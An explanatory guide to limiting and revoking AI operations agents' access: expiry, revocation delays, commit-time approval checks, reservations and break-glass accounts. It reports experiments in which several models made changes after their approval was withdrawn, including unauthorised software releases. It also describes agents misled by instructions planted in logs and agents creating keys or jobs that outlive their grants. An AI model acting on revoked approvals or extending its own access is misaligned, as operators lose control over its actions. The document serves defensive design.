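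A company can measure its own approvers with Anthropic's method, by occasionally sending them a fake dangerous request that has no effect if approved and recording their answer. Waiting for real cases would take too long if only one request in 1,000 is dangerous. About 30 fake requests would give a rough estimate, since an approver who refuses all of them probably misses fewer than 10% of dangerous requests.

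## How an agent's access ends: expiry, early revocation and what outlives them

In the checkout case, the approver accepts the request at 02:12 and the grant expires at 02:27. Four things should end by then, and each can outlast the one before it.

| | In the checkout case | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The record that the agent may change the payment timeout until 02:27 | Its end time, or a person who revokes it |
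| Credential | The token that the agent presents to the configuration store | The expiry time written into it, or a refusal by the store |
| Session | The agent's open connection to the store | Either side closing the connection |
| Work | A restart the agent has ordered, or a job it has scheduled | The work finishing, or somebody stopping it |

Revoking a grant early does not necessarily make the credentials issued under it expire. An AWS customer deleted a grant for S3, AWS's file storage, but the credentials issued under it kept working. The customer described the problem on AWS's forum under the title *temp credentials still valid despite deleted the s3 access grant*.

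Sessions can outlast the credentials used to open them. *Existing connections on certification expires* (Moskowitz, 2017) quotes the engineer Viktor Dukhovni, who explains that an encrypted connection continues after its certificate expires, until one side disconnects. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to servers, lets customers set an idle timeout or a rule that disconnects a session when its certificate expires. Without either, an inactive session stays open. Disconnecting at expiry is safer for an agent, because an agent that sends a command every few minutes never counts as idle.

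### Why a revoked credential can still work

Many services accept signed tokens that state what the holder may do and until when. The shop's configuration store can verify the signature and end time without contacting the issuer, which is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But if an engineer revokes the agent's access at 02:16, the token doesn't change, and the store will accept it until it expires at 02:27. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as extremely hard, or even impossible, when the receiver can validate a token entirely on its own.

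The delay can be long. Wong (2025) explains that people could keep using Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for software teams, for up to an hour after their company disabled their account. Deleting a key may not end access immediately either. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* reports a test in which Aikido Security deleted keys for Google's services and kept sending requests with them. Over ten trials, the keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes and a maximum of 23. An agent making one call every two seconds could make 690 calls in 23 minutes. If the checkout agent's access depended on such a key, deleting it at 02:16 might have no effect before the grant ended.

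The store could check every request with the issuer, but this would slow each call and make repairs during an outage depend on the issuer staying up. Companies mostly use three other methods.

The simplest way to end an agent's access is to give its tokens short lifetimes. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* suggests tokens that last about five minutes, which the agent must then refresh. Once the issuer refuses a refresh, access ends within five minutes. An agent making one call every two seconds could still make 150 calls in that time. Each refresh also adds a delay. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes for people's tokens and reports in *Continuous access evaluation* that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

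AWS administrators can cut off temporary credentials before they expire by adding a rule that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen time. The credentials remain valid for between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, but AWS checks their permissions on every request, so the rule works without changing the credentials themselves. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that adds this rule to a role, which is a set of permissions that users take on temporarily. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds in the future to catch credentials that someone obtains while the rule is still spreading through its systems.

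The rule has two weaknesses for operations agents. First, it applies to everyone using the role, so if the agent and the on-call engineer share one, revoking the agent's access also locks out the engineer during an outage. AWS can deny a single session instead, which is easier if the organization has given each run of the agent its own identity label. Second, the rule doesn't affect credentials issued after the cut-off, so a misled agent could take on the role again a minute later unless the organization also removes its right to do so.

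The third method is for the issuer to signal services to stop accepting someone's tokens. Insinuator's *Token theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that a service that receives the signal can refuse a token even if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, which is the whole length of the checkout grant. It also lets tokens last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual one hour, when both sides support the signals. A lost signal could therefore leave a revoked token usable for much longer.

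*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard signals for a revoked session and a changed credential, so that products from different companies can exchange them. It covers "human or robotic users". But the OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) does not require every product to support every signal, so the shop would need to check which signals its services act on.

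Even a revocation signal that arrives may have no effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, built a network with eight gateways, the checkpoints between agents and their tools. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. When the researchers broke the link between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored every revocation, but in each round of the test, 112 of 225 calls made after the revocation still took effect.

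About half the calls went through the disconnected gateways, so the proportion reflects the layout, not how often such faults occur. The researchers also tested a working AI agent on ten file and database tasks. When revocation worked normally, the gateways refused all 31 of the agent's further calls. With the fault, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes. An engineer who sees "revocation delivered" therefore still needs confirmation from each gateway and a check that changes have stopped.

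### AWS temporary delegation from request to expiry

AWS introduced temporary delegation in November 2025 as part of IAM, its system for managing permissions. It lets a product provider work in a customer's account for a limited time. AWS describes it as a tool for installing, maintaining and upgrading products, and lists partners such as Databricks, HashiCorp and SentinelOne. It isn't specific to AI agents, but a company selling an operations agent could use it if AWS accepted it as a partner.

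Suppose the online shop buys an agent from such a partner, and the agent has to set up log collection in the shop's AWS account. A shop engineer signs in to the partner's product and starts the set-up. The partner then creates the request and sends the engineer to AWS to review it. According to AWS's *IAM temporary delegation*, only Amazon products and approved partners can create requests, so the shop cannot use the feature for an agent it built itself.

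The engineer sees the product's name, the provider's AWS account and the identity the provider will use. AWS's *Initiate a temporary delegation request* describes an AI-written summary of the permissions, with the exact permissions one click away. The exact list is worth reading because a summary might use much the same words for access to one storage folder and access to all of them. An administrator who reviews the request also sees the provider's reason and the duration, and can reject the request with an explanation.

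Approving a request requires a specific permission. The provider receives temporary credentials derived from the approver's, a form of on-behalf-of access, so it gets only the requested rights that the approver holds. AWS compares the engineer's rights with the request and recommends either approving it or forwarding it to an administrator.

The provider can ask that access start only when the engineer releases it, after an administrator has approved the request, so the time doesn't run out while she is still choosing settings. Access then lasts for the duration in the request, up to 12 hours, or up to four hours if the approver is the root user, the login with full access that comes with an AWS account.

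Either the engineer or an administrator can revoke the access early. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* says that this ends the provider's session immediately, interrupts any work in progress and leaves a record in the account's activity log. Revocation does not work if the root user approved the request. AWS gives no reason there, but it is likely that nobody can change a root user's permissions. The shop would then have to wait up to four hours for the access to expire, long enough for 7,200 calls at one every two seconds.

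The provider may also keep access after the grant expires. During its 12 hours, the provider can create a new role in the shop's account if the request allows it, and that role outlasts the grant. AWS requires a permission boundary, which limits what the role can ever do, and shows it to the approver in advance. But the boundary has no end date. An agent that collects logs every night needs some form of lasting access, but an approver who notices only "12 hours" could grant standing access without meaning to.

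### What a time limit achieves, in numbers

Suppose the shop's agent needs write access six times a month, for 30 minutes each time. Standing access would cover all 720 hours of a 30-day month, while six temporary grants would cover only three. A thief who copied the agent's credentials at a random moment would then have about one chance in 240 of finding write access active.

The cut protects much less against instructions planted in the logs, because the agent reads them shortly before it receives a grant. An attacker who can cause an outage can even choose when this happens.

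At one call every two seconds, an agent can make 900 calls in each half-hour window and 450 under the 15-minute checkout grant. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives a general formula: the number of calls an agent can make after revocation is at most its call rate multiplied by the remaining lifetime of its credential. Halving the lifetime therefore leaves this limit unchanged if the next model works twice as fast.

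*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, suggests limiting the number of operations instead, and argues that this keeps the damage within a known limit even if revocation arrives late. Parakhin compared the methods in a simulation of a sales agent that made 100 calls per time step.

| How access ended after revocation | Calls the agent could still make |
|---|---|
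| A credential that expired after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| A periodic check with the issuer | 2,400 |
| A signal that took 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| A credential that allowed 50 calls | 50 |

These figures follow from the settings, because the agent worked at a constant speed. In another of Parakhin's simulations, with much slower banking agents, a limit of 60 calls did slightly worse on average than expiry, with about 32 unauthorised calls compared with 30. The limit matters most for fast agents. It also adds some delay, because an agent must return to the issuer whenever it uses up its calls, which happens five times as often with 10 calls per credential as with 50.

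Counting calls doesn't limit what each call can do. One call is enough to delete the shop's configuration, so a grant has to restrict several things at once. For the checkout repair, the restrictions could build up like this:

| Limit added | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Make 450 changes of any kind to the configuration |
| Three writes | Delete the configuration, or change the bank details |
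| Only updates, no deletions | Change the bank details |
| Only the card-payment timeout | Set the timeout to zero, or to an hour |
| Only values from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds | Choose a poor value within a tolerable range |

The time limit still matters, because it prevents somebody from using the right next month, when the bank may need a different timeout.

Limits on amounts matter more for repairs that consume something. An agent that adds servers during a busy sale needs a maximum number of servers, and one that issues refunds needs a maximum for each refund and for the total. Running totals should carry over from one grant to the next. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of ten servers per grant could request six grants and start 60 servers.

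### What expiry cannot undo

Expiry prevents the agent from doing more, but it does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent deletes the order history at 02:14, the data is still gone at 02:28, and only a backup will restore it. The agent may also remember customer records that it read with the extra access. Parakhin points out that revoking a credential does not erase what the agent has learned, so the shop may also have to end the run and delete the agent's memory.

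Work that another system has accepted can also continue without the agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, scheduled jobs, automatic retries and tasks passed to other agents. For example, the checkout agent might schedule a job that rewrites the payment settings every hour. The job would keep running after the agent's access ends because the scheduler runs it under the scheduler's own identity.

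Stopping the agent might not stop the job either. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in common agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, some actions take effect after the framework reports that it has cancelled a run or timed it out. *Airlock* (2026) reports that CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, has time limits but no command to stop a run. It also reports that A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, lets an operator cancel one task at a time but doesn't guarantee that the cancellation succeeds.

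Zhu and Wang tested what stops a scheduled action. They used a small program and harmless records in place of real services, so their results demonstrate the mechanism but not how often it matters. In two runs, the program acknowledged a cancellation, but the action took effect anyway. In a third, they also withdrew the authority behind the task, but the action still went through because it had already been scheduled. The action failed only in runs where the system receiving it had a rule to refuse anything based on the old authority. The shop's payment settings therefore need such a rule, because a rule in the agent's own software would come too late.

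A credential created during the window is more dangerous than a scheduled job, because its holder can use it for new purposes. An agent with broad rights could create an access key that has its own expiry date, or none. The agent might also pass part of its access to a helper agent, which could pass it on again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation down such chains "largely unsolved" when each agent can pass on a token without contacting the issuer. Leaving the right to create keys, roles or scheduled jobs out of the grant, unless the repair needs it, is easier than cleaning up afterwards.

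Deleting everything connected with the agent would be crude, because it could also stop work that somebody else properly authorised. Zhu and Wang give the example of a worker program that serves two separate tasks. If the shop revokes one task's authority, the worker should continue only under the other task's authority, which requires a record of whose authority each job uses.

### Renewal, and losing access halfway through a repair

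Short grants are safer, but they can expire mid-repair if the work takes longer than expected. Suppose the shop runs its checkout in three data centres, and the agent changes the timeout in one data centre at a time to watch the effect. If the grant expires after the second change, customers served by the third still cannot pay, and the agent can neither finish the job nor undo it. A half-finished move of customer records between two databases could be worse than the original fault.

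Automatic renewal avoids the interruption but can defeat the purpose of expiry, since a 15-minute credential that renews itself 96 times a day is standing access. The shop can keep the benefit of short credentials by letting them renew only until the grant ends. The agent could renew a five-minute credential twice between 02:12 and 02:27 without new approval, as long as nobody had revoked the grant. Access after 02:27 would need new approval, and the approver should see what the agent has already changed.

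Some designs make renewal depend on supervision. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes heartbeat-bound credentials, which lapse unless the agent or program in charge of an agent, called its parent, regularly sends a signal (the heartbeat) proving that the parent is still running. This stops an agent from working indefinitely after its parent has crashed. During an outage, however, the fault under repair might also block the heartbeat, and the agent would lose its access when the shop most needed it to have it.

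An agent can reduce the risk of its access expiring partway through a change by checking how much time is left before it starts each step. If changing one data centre takes four minutes and restoring it takes another four, the agent should not begin with less than eight minutes left. It could also have a separate permission that lasts slightly longer and only allows it to restore the old value. The agent could then undo a change after its main access expires, but could not try further repairs.

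When an agent's access expires as planned, it is usually sensible to let the agent finish its current step. AWS advises customers to make sure that revoking access won't disrupt critical operations. But if the agent appears to be following an attacker's instructions, any delay allows more damage, so the shop should revoke its access immediately and give the half-finished repair to an engineer.

Surapani and colleagues list events that should lead to revocation, including unusual patterns of calls, signs of planted instructions, and a change to the agent's model or its standing instructions. The last is easy to overlook, but if the shop's supplier updates the model at 02:20, the program holding the grant is no longer quite the one the engineer approved.

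Most grants should end early because the work is done. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the agent a penalty for the rights it holds, so that it can give them up when it no longer needs them. If the checkout agent finishes at 02:16 and returns its access, an attacker has 11 fewer minutes to use that access. The access system should still enforce the 02:27 limit, because a misled agent may not return its access.

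### A checklist for closing a grant

1. End the grant in the access system and cancel any pending request to extend it.
2. Revoke the credential, and make sure the agent cannot obtain another under the same approval.
3. Close the agent's open connections to every system the grant covered.
4. Try the old credential on each of those systems with a harmless request. Repeat the test until the normal delay for revocation has passed.
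5. Find the jobs, queued messages and helper agents that the run started. Stop those that nobody needs, and name an owner for the rest.
6. Find the keys, accounts, roles and access rules created during the window. Delete them, or give each one an owner and an end date.
7. Compare the live system with the approved change. In the checkout case, one value should have gone from 30 to 3,000 and nothing else should differ.
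8. Restore anything the agent damaged, and assign any unfinished repair to a named person.
9. Delete sensitive data that the agent copied or kept in its memory.
10. Store the approval with the activity logs and the results of these checks. If a system gives no answer, record its state as unknown and keep the case open.

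## Whether an approval still holds when the agent acts

At 02:12 the engineer accepts the agent's request, and at 02:14 the agent writes the new payment timeout. In those two minutes she might hear that the bank is moving its servers and withdraw her approval, or a colleague might roll back the faulty release. In either case, the agent has already prepared its command and can still send it. If the configuration store checks only the agent's credential, the write succeeds and the agent reports that the repair is finished. Revoking the credential would help if the revocation reached the store in time, but nobody would think to revoke it just because a colleague had rolled back the release.

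*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization as a remedy. At the moment a change becomes permanent, the service making it checks that an approval still covers it.

Real products have failed in this way. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the AI agents Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed. For example, a user approved running a script, the script's text changed, and OpenClaw ran the new text. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the agent did something the approval had never covered. For example, Cursor asked users to approve a command without showing its arguments, and Claude Code had approval for one fixed version of a plugin but ran the newest code from a branch with the same name. Thirteen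 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is a poor guide to how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Version checks and approval checks

Many systems already refuse a change that is based on outdated information. Kubernetes gives every object a version number. A program that replaces an object must send the version it read, and the server returns a conflict error if the object has changed since. Terraform can save a plan of changes for somebody to review and apply later. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains that the plan includes a serial number, which Terraform compares with the latest one before it applies the plan.

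Either check could stop the checkout agent from overwriting a colleague's correction, but neither would detect that the engineer had withdrawn her approval, because the withdrawal doesn't change the payment settings or their version number. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats passing a saved plan as approval, including for deletions, and requires no separate approval. An agent that can pass the file can therefore supply the approval itself.

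A system can also make the opposite mistake and check only for revoked grants. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), such a check passed every test in which somebody cancelled a grant but failed every test in which another session changed the resource. Santos-Grueiro also examined versions of LangChain and OpenHands, two toolkits for building agents. Once a person had approved an action, both toolkits ran it without rereading the approval or the state of the system.

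### The conditions one approval must meet

Commit-time authorization asks five things of an approval.

| Condition | In notation | In the checkout case |
|---|---|---|
| A live grant | Live(g, c) | The engineer's approval names this exact change, and she has not withdrawn it |
| Current facts | Current(P) | The timeout is still 30, and the release is still the one she looked at |
| Finished prerequisites | Ready(O) | The backup of the old settings is complete |
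| A match with the exact action | Bound(b, c) | The command sets the card-payment timeout to 3,000 and does nothing else |
| A permitted route | Eligible(e) | The command comes from the run she approved, and nobody has cancelled that run |

In the notation, c is the change that the agent presents. It consists of an identifier, a target, an operation and a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the content that no longer matches if anyone alters the content. The letter σ stands for the true state of affairs, as the responsible services record it, and x is the pair (σ, c). A candidate J = (g, P, O, b, e) is one approval together with its evidence. Leaving out the paper's subscripts, the rule is:

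Valid(x, J) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

The sign ∧ means "and". Shape requires each piece of evidence the policy asks for to be present exactly once. Trusted requires each piece to come from a service entitled to issue it, so the agent cannot issue its own evidence. Coherent requires all the pieces to refer to the same approval. A policy may omit facts, prerequisites or a route for kinds of change where they don't matter, but must always require a grant and an exact match.

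Several approvals may cover the same change, and one good one is enough. If C is the set of candidates, the service may make the change when:

CTA(x, C) = ∃J ∈ C such that Valid(x, J)

The sign ∃ means "there exists", so if two engineers approve the repair and one withdraws, the agent may still go ahead on the other's approval. A shop might not want that, since the engineer who withdrew may be the one who knows about the bank's server move. To prevent it, the shop would have to add "nobody has objected" to the facts that the policy requires.

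Other researchers have worked out the exact match in more detail. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) deals with agents that use web pages, where a hostile page can change the recipient of a payment just after a person clicks "Approve". It proposes recording the approved recipient and amount, comparing them with the request as it leaves the browser, and asking the person again if they differ. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) covers approvers who edit a request before accepting it. Its system stores fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and allows only the result to run. If the engineer lowered the new timeout from 3,000 to 2,500, the agent could not set it to 3,000 under that approval.

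An approval can stop being valid if the facts change before the agent acts, even when the action exactly matches what was approved. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), somebody approves payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the vendor. The invoice, the amount and the approval are unchanged, but the approval no longer permits the payment.

### Why parts of two approvals do not make one

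Santos-Grueiro uses a support ticket to explain why a single approval has to meet every condition. An approver gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, creating version 8, and an approver gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still unrevoked, but it was given for version 7.

An agent now asks to change the ticket's status. It could present three sets of evidence.

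| Evidence | Is the grant live? | Is the version current? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of approval 3 | Yes | No, it names version 7 | Refused |
| All of approval 4 | No | Yes, it names version 8 | Refused |
| The grant from approval 3 and the version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | Refused only because the parts name different approvals |

A service that checked the grant and the version separately would accept the mixture, because the grant is live and the version is current. But approval 3 came from someone who had seen only version 7, and the only approval for version 8 no longer stands, so nobody currently agrees to this change on the ticket as it now reads.

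The faulty check confirms only that each condition is met by some approval, when it should confirm that a single approval meets all of them. An agent, or a program it influences, can exploit this without forging anything, by combining facts that are each true.

If approval 4 were still live, evidence from approval 4 alone would pass, but the mixture would still fail. Santos-Grueiro used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that every change accepted under a policy requiring a version has a live grant given at the current version. The proof assumes that the services issuing the evidence are honest and never reuse an approval identifier. If the approvals in the mixture shared an identifier, the mixture would look like a single approval and pass.

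Mixed approvals have so far appeared only in tests designed to produce them, and none of the 17 advisories involves one. In a test with LangChain, removing the comparison of identifiers let a mixed request through, and restoring it blocked the request. The fix took only seven lines of code, so it is worth making even if the fault is rare.

### Making the check part of the change

An approval can disappear a few milliseconds after a check passes, before the write happens. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* concludes that a check protects a write only if the two form one atomic step, with nothing else able to happen between them. Databases have long offered such steps. If the configuration store also keeps the record of approvals, it could lock the payment setting, check the approval, write the value and release the lock.

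Santos-Grueiro compared several arrangements on three small services, testing each arrangement with 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised changes. With no check, all 12 unauthorised changes went through. A separate check of the resource just before the write still let 9 through. A full check inside the write stopped all 12, and every arrangement allowed all the authorised changes. Safety was the same whether the service did all the checking itself or had help from CommitGate, a program Santos-Grueiro wrote to select a valid approval.

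A careful agent cannot replace this check. In LangChain, the model requests a write, a person approves it, and LangChain runs it without calling the model again, so the model has no chance to respond to a change in the facts after approval. Santos-Grueiro made such a change in 23 runs, and LangChain made all 28 of the writes involved. With the check in place, the service refused all 28.

The check can also block harmless work. If one version number covers the entire ticket, a change to a field unrelated to the request will invalidate the approval. This happened to all five models that Santos-Grueiro tested, three or four times each. For the shop, an edit to a banner on the checkout page could block the payment repair during an outage. Tying the approval only to the facts it depends on solves this. In nine harmless cases, approvals tied to a counter for the whole service failed every time,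 while narrower ones always worked.

CommitGate adds little delay. It took between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds longer to decide than a simpler program applying the same policy, and added less than a millisecond on average to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures don't show how much time checking adds compared with not checking, but even the whole process is too short to matter in a repair that has already waited minutes for a person.

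### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would respect a withdrawn approval without being forced to. Five models worked through 18 tasks on local services, such as updating a ticket. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed another fact it depended on.

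In some runs the agent received no signal. In others it received a factual notice when it finished preparing the change, or had a tool to look up the current status. For runs where the service did not check, the table shows how many times the agent completed its task through an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
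| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because Anthropic's safety filter blocked many of its requests, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

The first column partly reflects changes the agents could not have known about, because no ordinary tool would have shown that an approval had been withdrawn or a route cancelled. But in 14 of the 36 runs, an ordinary read would have revealed the change, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 still went ahead in 9 of those and Gemma in 13.

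Notices worked well for the three most capable models. Of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, 12 happened because it had sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

A status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 12, and Qwen in none. A company that adds such a tool should therefore have its own software send the status to the agent rather than rely on the agent to check.

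When the service did check, no unauthorised change went through, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The service also refused no legitimate writes in runs where nothing had changed, which is a more useful finding.

Software release tasks tested the same thing over a longer piece of work. The agents fixed old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested the code and published it. Permission to publish to production was revoked after the agent had read it. When the release service checked only the state of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published all 12 changes whose permission had been revoked. When it also checked the permission, they published none of them, and all 12 releases in a separate authorised set went through.

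None of these three models looked up the status before first trying to publish. After the refusal, they published to a separate staging area in 11 of the 12 runs and stopped in the other. They had permission for staging, and their instructions named it as the fallback, so this shows they could follow a planned alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when nothing had changed, so little can be learned about approvals from their results.

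All the code the three models published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorised releases. A company that judges its agents by finished work would have counted those releases as successes. Santos-Grueiro added approvals to three tasks from τ-bench, a well-known benchmark of customer-service agents, and withdrew those approvals at the last moment. The benchmark's official scoring still gave full credit for every unauthorised change.

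### Single-use reservations

The store can check an approval and write a value in one step only if it holds both. At most companies, one service records approvals and another holds the settings. The store could query the approval service to check that the engineer's approval still stands, but she might withdraw it while the reply is in transit.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. Just before the change, the approval service checks the approval and issues a token that permits one exact change. The token names the grant, the policy version, the change, the resource version and an expiry time, and carries a number that the service never reuses. The store checks the token, uses it up and makes the change in one step. A second attempt with the same token fails, even if the token has not expired.

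In a test with separate approval and ticket services, the owner revoked an approval after the last check. Several weaker defences failed to stop the write, including comparing version numbers and rechecking both services shortly beforehand. Only the reservation stopped it, because the approval service did not issue one for a revoked approval.

A reservation stays usable until it expires, even if the engineer has withdrawn the approval behind it, as with any token that a service checks on its own. Differences between the two services' clocks can keep it usable slightly longer.

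The store can accept a reservation for up to τ + 2ε after issue, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error of either the approval service's clock or the store's. If the reservation lasts 60 seconds and each clock is within one second of the true time, the limit is 62 seconds. For example, the approval service issues a reservation at 02:13:00, but its clock is a second fast and reads 02:13:01, so it sets the expiry at 02:14:01. The store's clock is a second slow and does not reach 02:14:01 until the true time is 02:14:02. An engineer who withdrew her approval at 02:13:05 might have to wait 57 seconds to be sure that the agent could no longer use it.

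The store still checks the resource's version, but nothing rechecks prerequisites and routes. If somebody cancels the agent's run after the approval service has issued the reservation, the agent can still use that reservation. Stopping a change immediately would require either a reservation that the approval service can revoke or a single step in which both services commit. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawal during a reservation's life only with simulated clock ticks, and in those tests the store behaved as the formula predicts.

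A shorter lifetime narrows the gap but can cause reservations to expire unused. In one test where 16 workers shared a single program, a typical reservation took 342 milliseconds to reach the store, and almost none arrived within the 100-millisecond limit. When each worker had its own program, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and more than 95% arrived in time. For a single repair at night, a lifetime of a few seconds would probably be enough.

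Adjusting an approval's lifetime doesn't help when several agents want to change the same target. In groups of 16 simultaneous changes to one target, the first succeeded and changed the version number, so the other 15 failed. Their agents would have to read the new version and seek approval again.

### Keeping the facts still while a person decides

A person may take ten minutes to answer a request, and the facts may change in that time. Suppose a shop allows ten servers for its checkout and eight are running. An agent asks for two more. While a manager considers the request, another agent starts one. The manager approves, but a check made just before the servers are added has to block the request, because the total would reach eleven.

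Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, measured how often approvals become invalid when other requests compete for the same budget. In their test, checking the budget again after the person's decision kept spending within the limit but invalidated every pending approval. Two other methods preserved them all. One makes competing requests wait until the person has decided. The other reserves the requested amount at once, so competing requests are refused immediately.

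Both methods slowed unrelated work when the system was busy, and the test assumed that a person answers in one second. If the answer took ten minutes, an unread request could keep two servers from an agent that needs them for an emergency. Setting capacity aside makes most sense with a short limit on how long the request may wait. It also cannot prevent every change, since no lock in the shop's systems will stop the bank from moving its servers.

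### Two assumptions

Commit-time authorization protects only the changes that pass through the check. An agent that holds the password to the shop's database can write the timeout directly, without going through the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the credential to the component that checks the approval, not to the agent. They reconstructed 271,035 past decisions rather than running the system, so their evidence does not show how well companies keep credentials away from agents. Peng and Wu add that administrators' scripts can also break the guarantee if they change the same data without going through the check.

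Queued work needs the same check when it takes effect. Asking each service whether it has work waiting is not a safe alternative because, as Zhu and Wang point out, two services can both correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.

The other assumption is that the policy lists every fact that matters. If the engineer agreed to the repair because she believed the bank's systems were stable, but the policy lists only the timeout and the release, the check will still pass after the bank starts its move.

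*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions in a similar system. The system stopped all 1,200 invalid changes that involved facts its policy covered, not counting repeated changes. On a broader set of 2,560 attacks written by other researchers, it let 25% through, mostly because its policy left out facts such as where a piece of data had come from. Shu also tested a rebuilt version of Santos-Grueiro's monitor, which let 44.5% through. Santos-Grueiro objects that the rebuilt version used a different policy and service to make the changes, so the figure does not measure the original. Both results fit the view that a correct check does not fully protect a system if its policy is incomplete.

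Adding every conceivable fact to the policy would make it too strict, because each one is another reason to refuse a good repair. For the payment timeout, the shop could start with the timeout's current value, the release that changed it, and a flag that the payments team must remember to set whenever the bank announces work.

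## Break-glass access for people

A configuration store that blocks every change without a current approval will also block a good repair when nobody can approve it. In the checkout case, the administrator might sleep through the call, or the fault that stopped the payments might also have stopped the service that records approvals. Break-glass access lets the shop change the configuration without prior approval.

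In *Design for Least Privilege*, part of Google's published guidance on running secure services, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues describe a break-glass mechanism that bypasses the authorisation system completely. Such a mechanism would be very useful to an attacker, so most of the design work goes into making it dependable in an emergency and unattractive the rest of the time.

### How an approval system can lock everyone out

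Microsoft lists several ways a company can lose control of its own accounts. The central sign-in service may fail, or a phone network may go down and stop every administrator from completing the second step of signing in. Microsoft also describes a lockout caused by temporary elevation. If a company grants its top administrator roles only on request and with approval, and the last named approver leaves, the system lets anyone who currently holds one of those roles approve requests instead. If no one holds one at that point, the company can't approve any new requests.

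AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* describes a company whose sign-in service is down for four hours, during which a surge of customers arrives. The company needs to raise the limit on how many servers it may run. Its own systems are healthy, but without an emergency path it would turn customers away until the sign-in service recovered.

The right path depends on what has failed and what still works.

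| What has failed | A way in |
|---|---|
| The approver does not answer | An override inside the access system, which is still running |
| The company's central sign-in service | A separate account at the cloud provider, with its own password and second factor |
| The settings that connect the sign-in service to the cloud | An emergency account that can repair those settings |
| The cloud provider's own access portal | A direct connection from the company's sign-in service to a prepared emergency account |

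For the last case, AWS's *Emergency failover process* begins with an administrator switching on the direct connection in the company's sign-in service. This would be impossible if the sign-in service itself had failed. AWS therefore recommends a separate written procedure for each kind of failure, including how to confirm the failure is real. It adds that specific procedures make people less likely to use one general emergency route as a shortcut for everything.

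### Building the emergency path

Barrett and colleagues would generally limit break-glass access to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. Those engineers can share an account or have their own. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that belong to no particular employee, with their security keys in fireproof safes in separate places. It also accepts a personal emergency account for each administrator, which makes it easier to hold people accountable and lets them work remotely. AWS describes a similar choice. With personal accounts, the log shows who signed in, but the company has to manage several long-lived passwords. If people share one login, an investigator has to check the password vault's records to learn who took the password out.

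Personal accounts suit break-glass access better than shared ones because it relies on knowing afterwards who acted. They also suit the checkout case, where an engineer at home at 02:15 cannot easily reach credentials kept in an office safe.

A company may not want anyone to use break-glass access alone. *Break-Glass Access Best Practices*, from Akeyless, which sells software for storing passwords and keys, suggests giving the password to one person and control of the second factor to another. AWS tells customers to require approval from a colleague or manager where appropriate, with backup approvers and an escalation chain. Both measures make misuse harder, but they bring back the problem of someone not answering. The shop could let one engineer restore old checkout settings by herself and require two people for anything broader.

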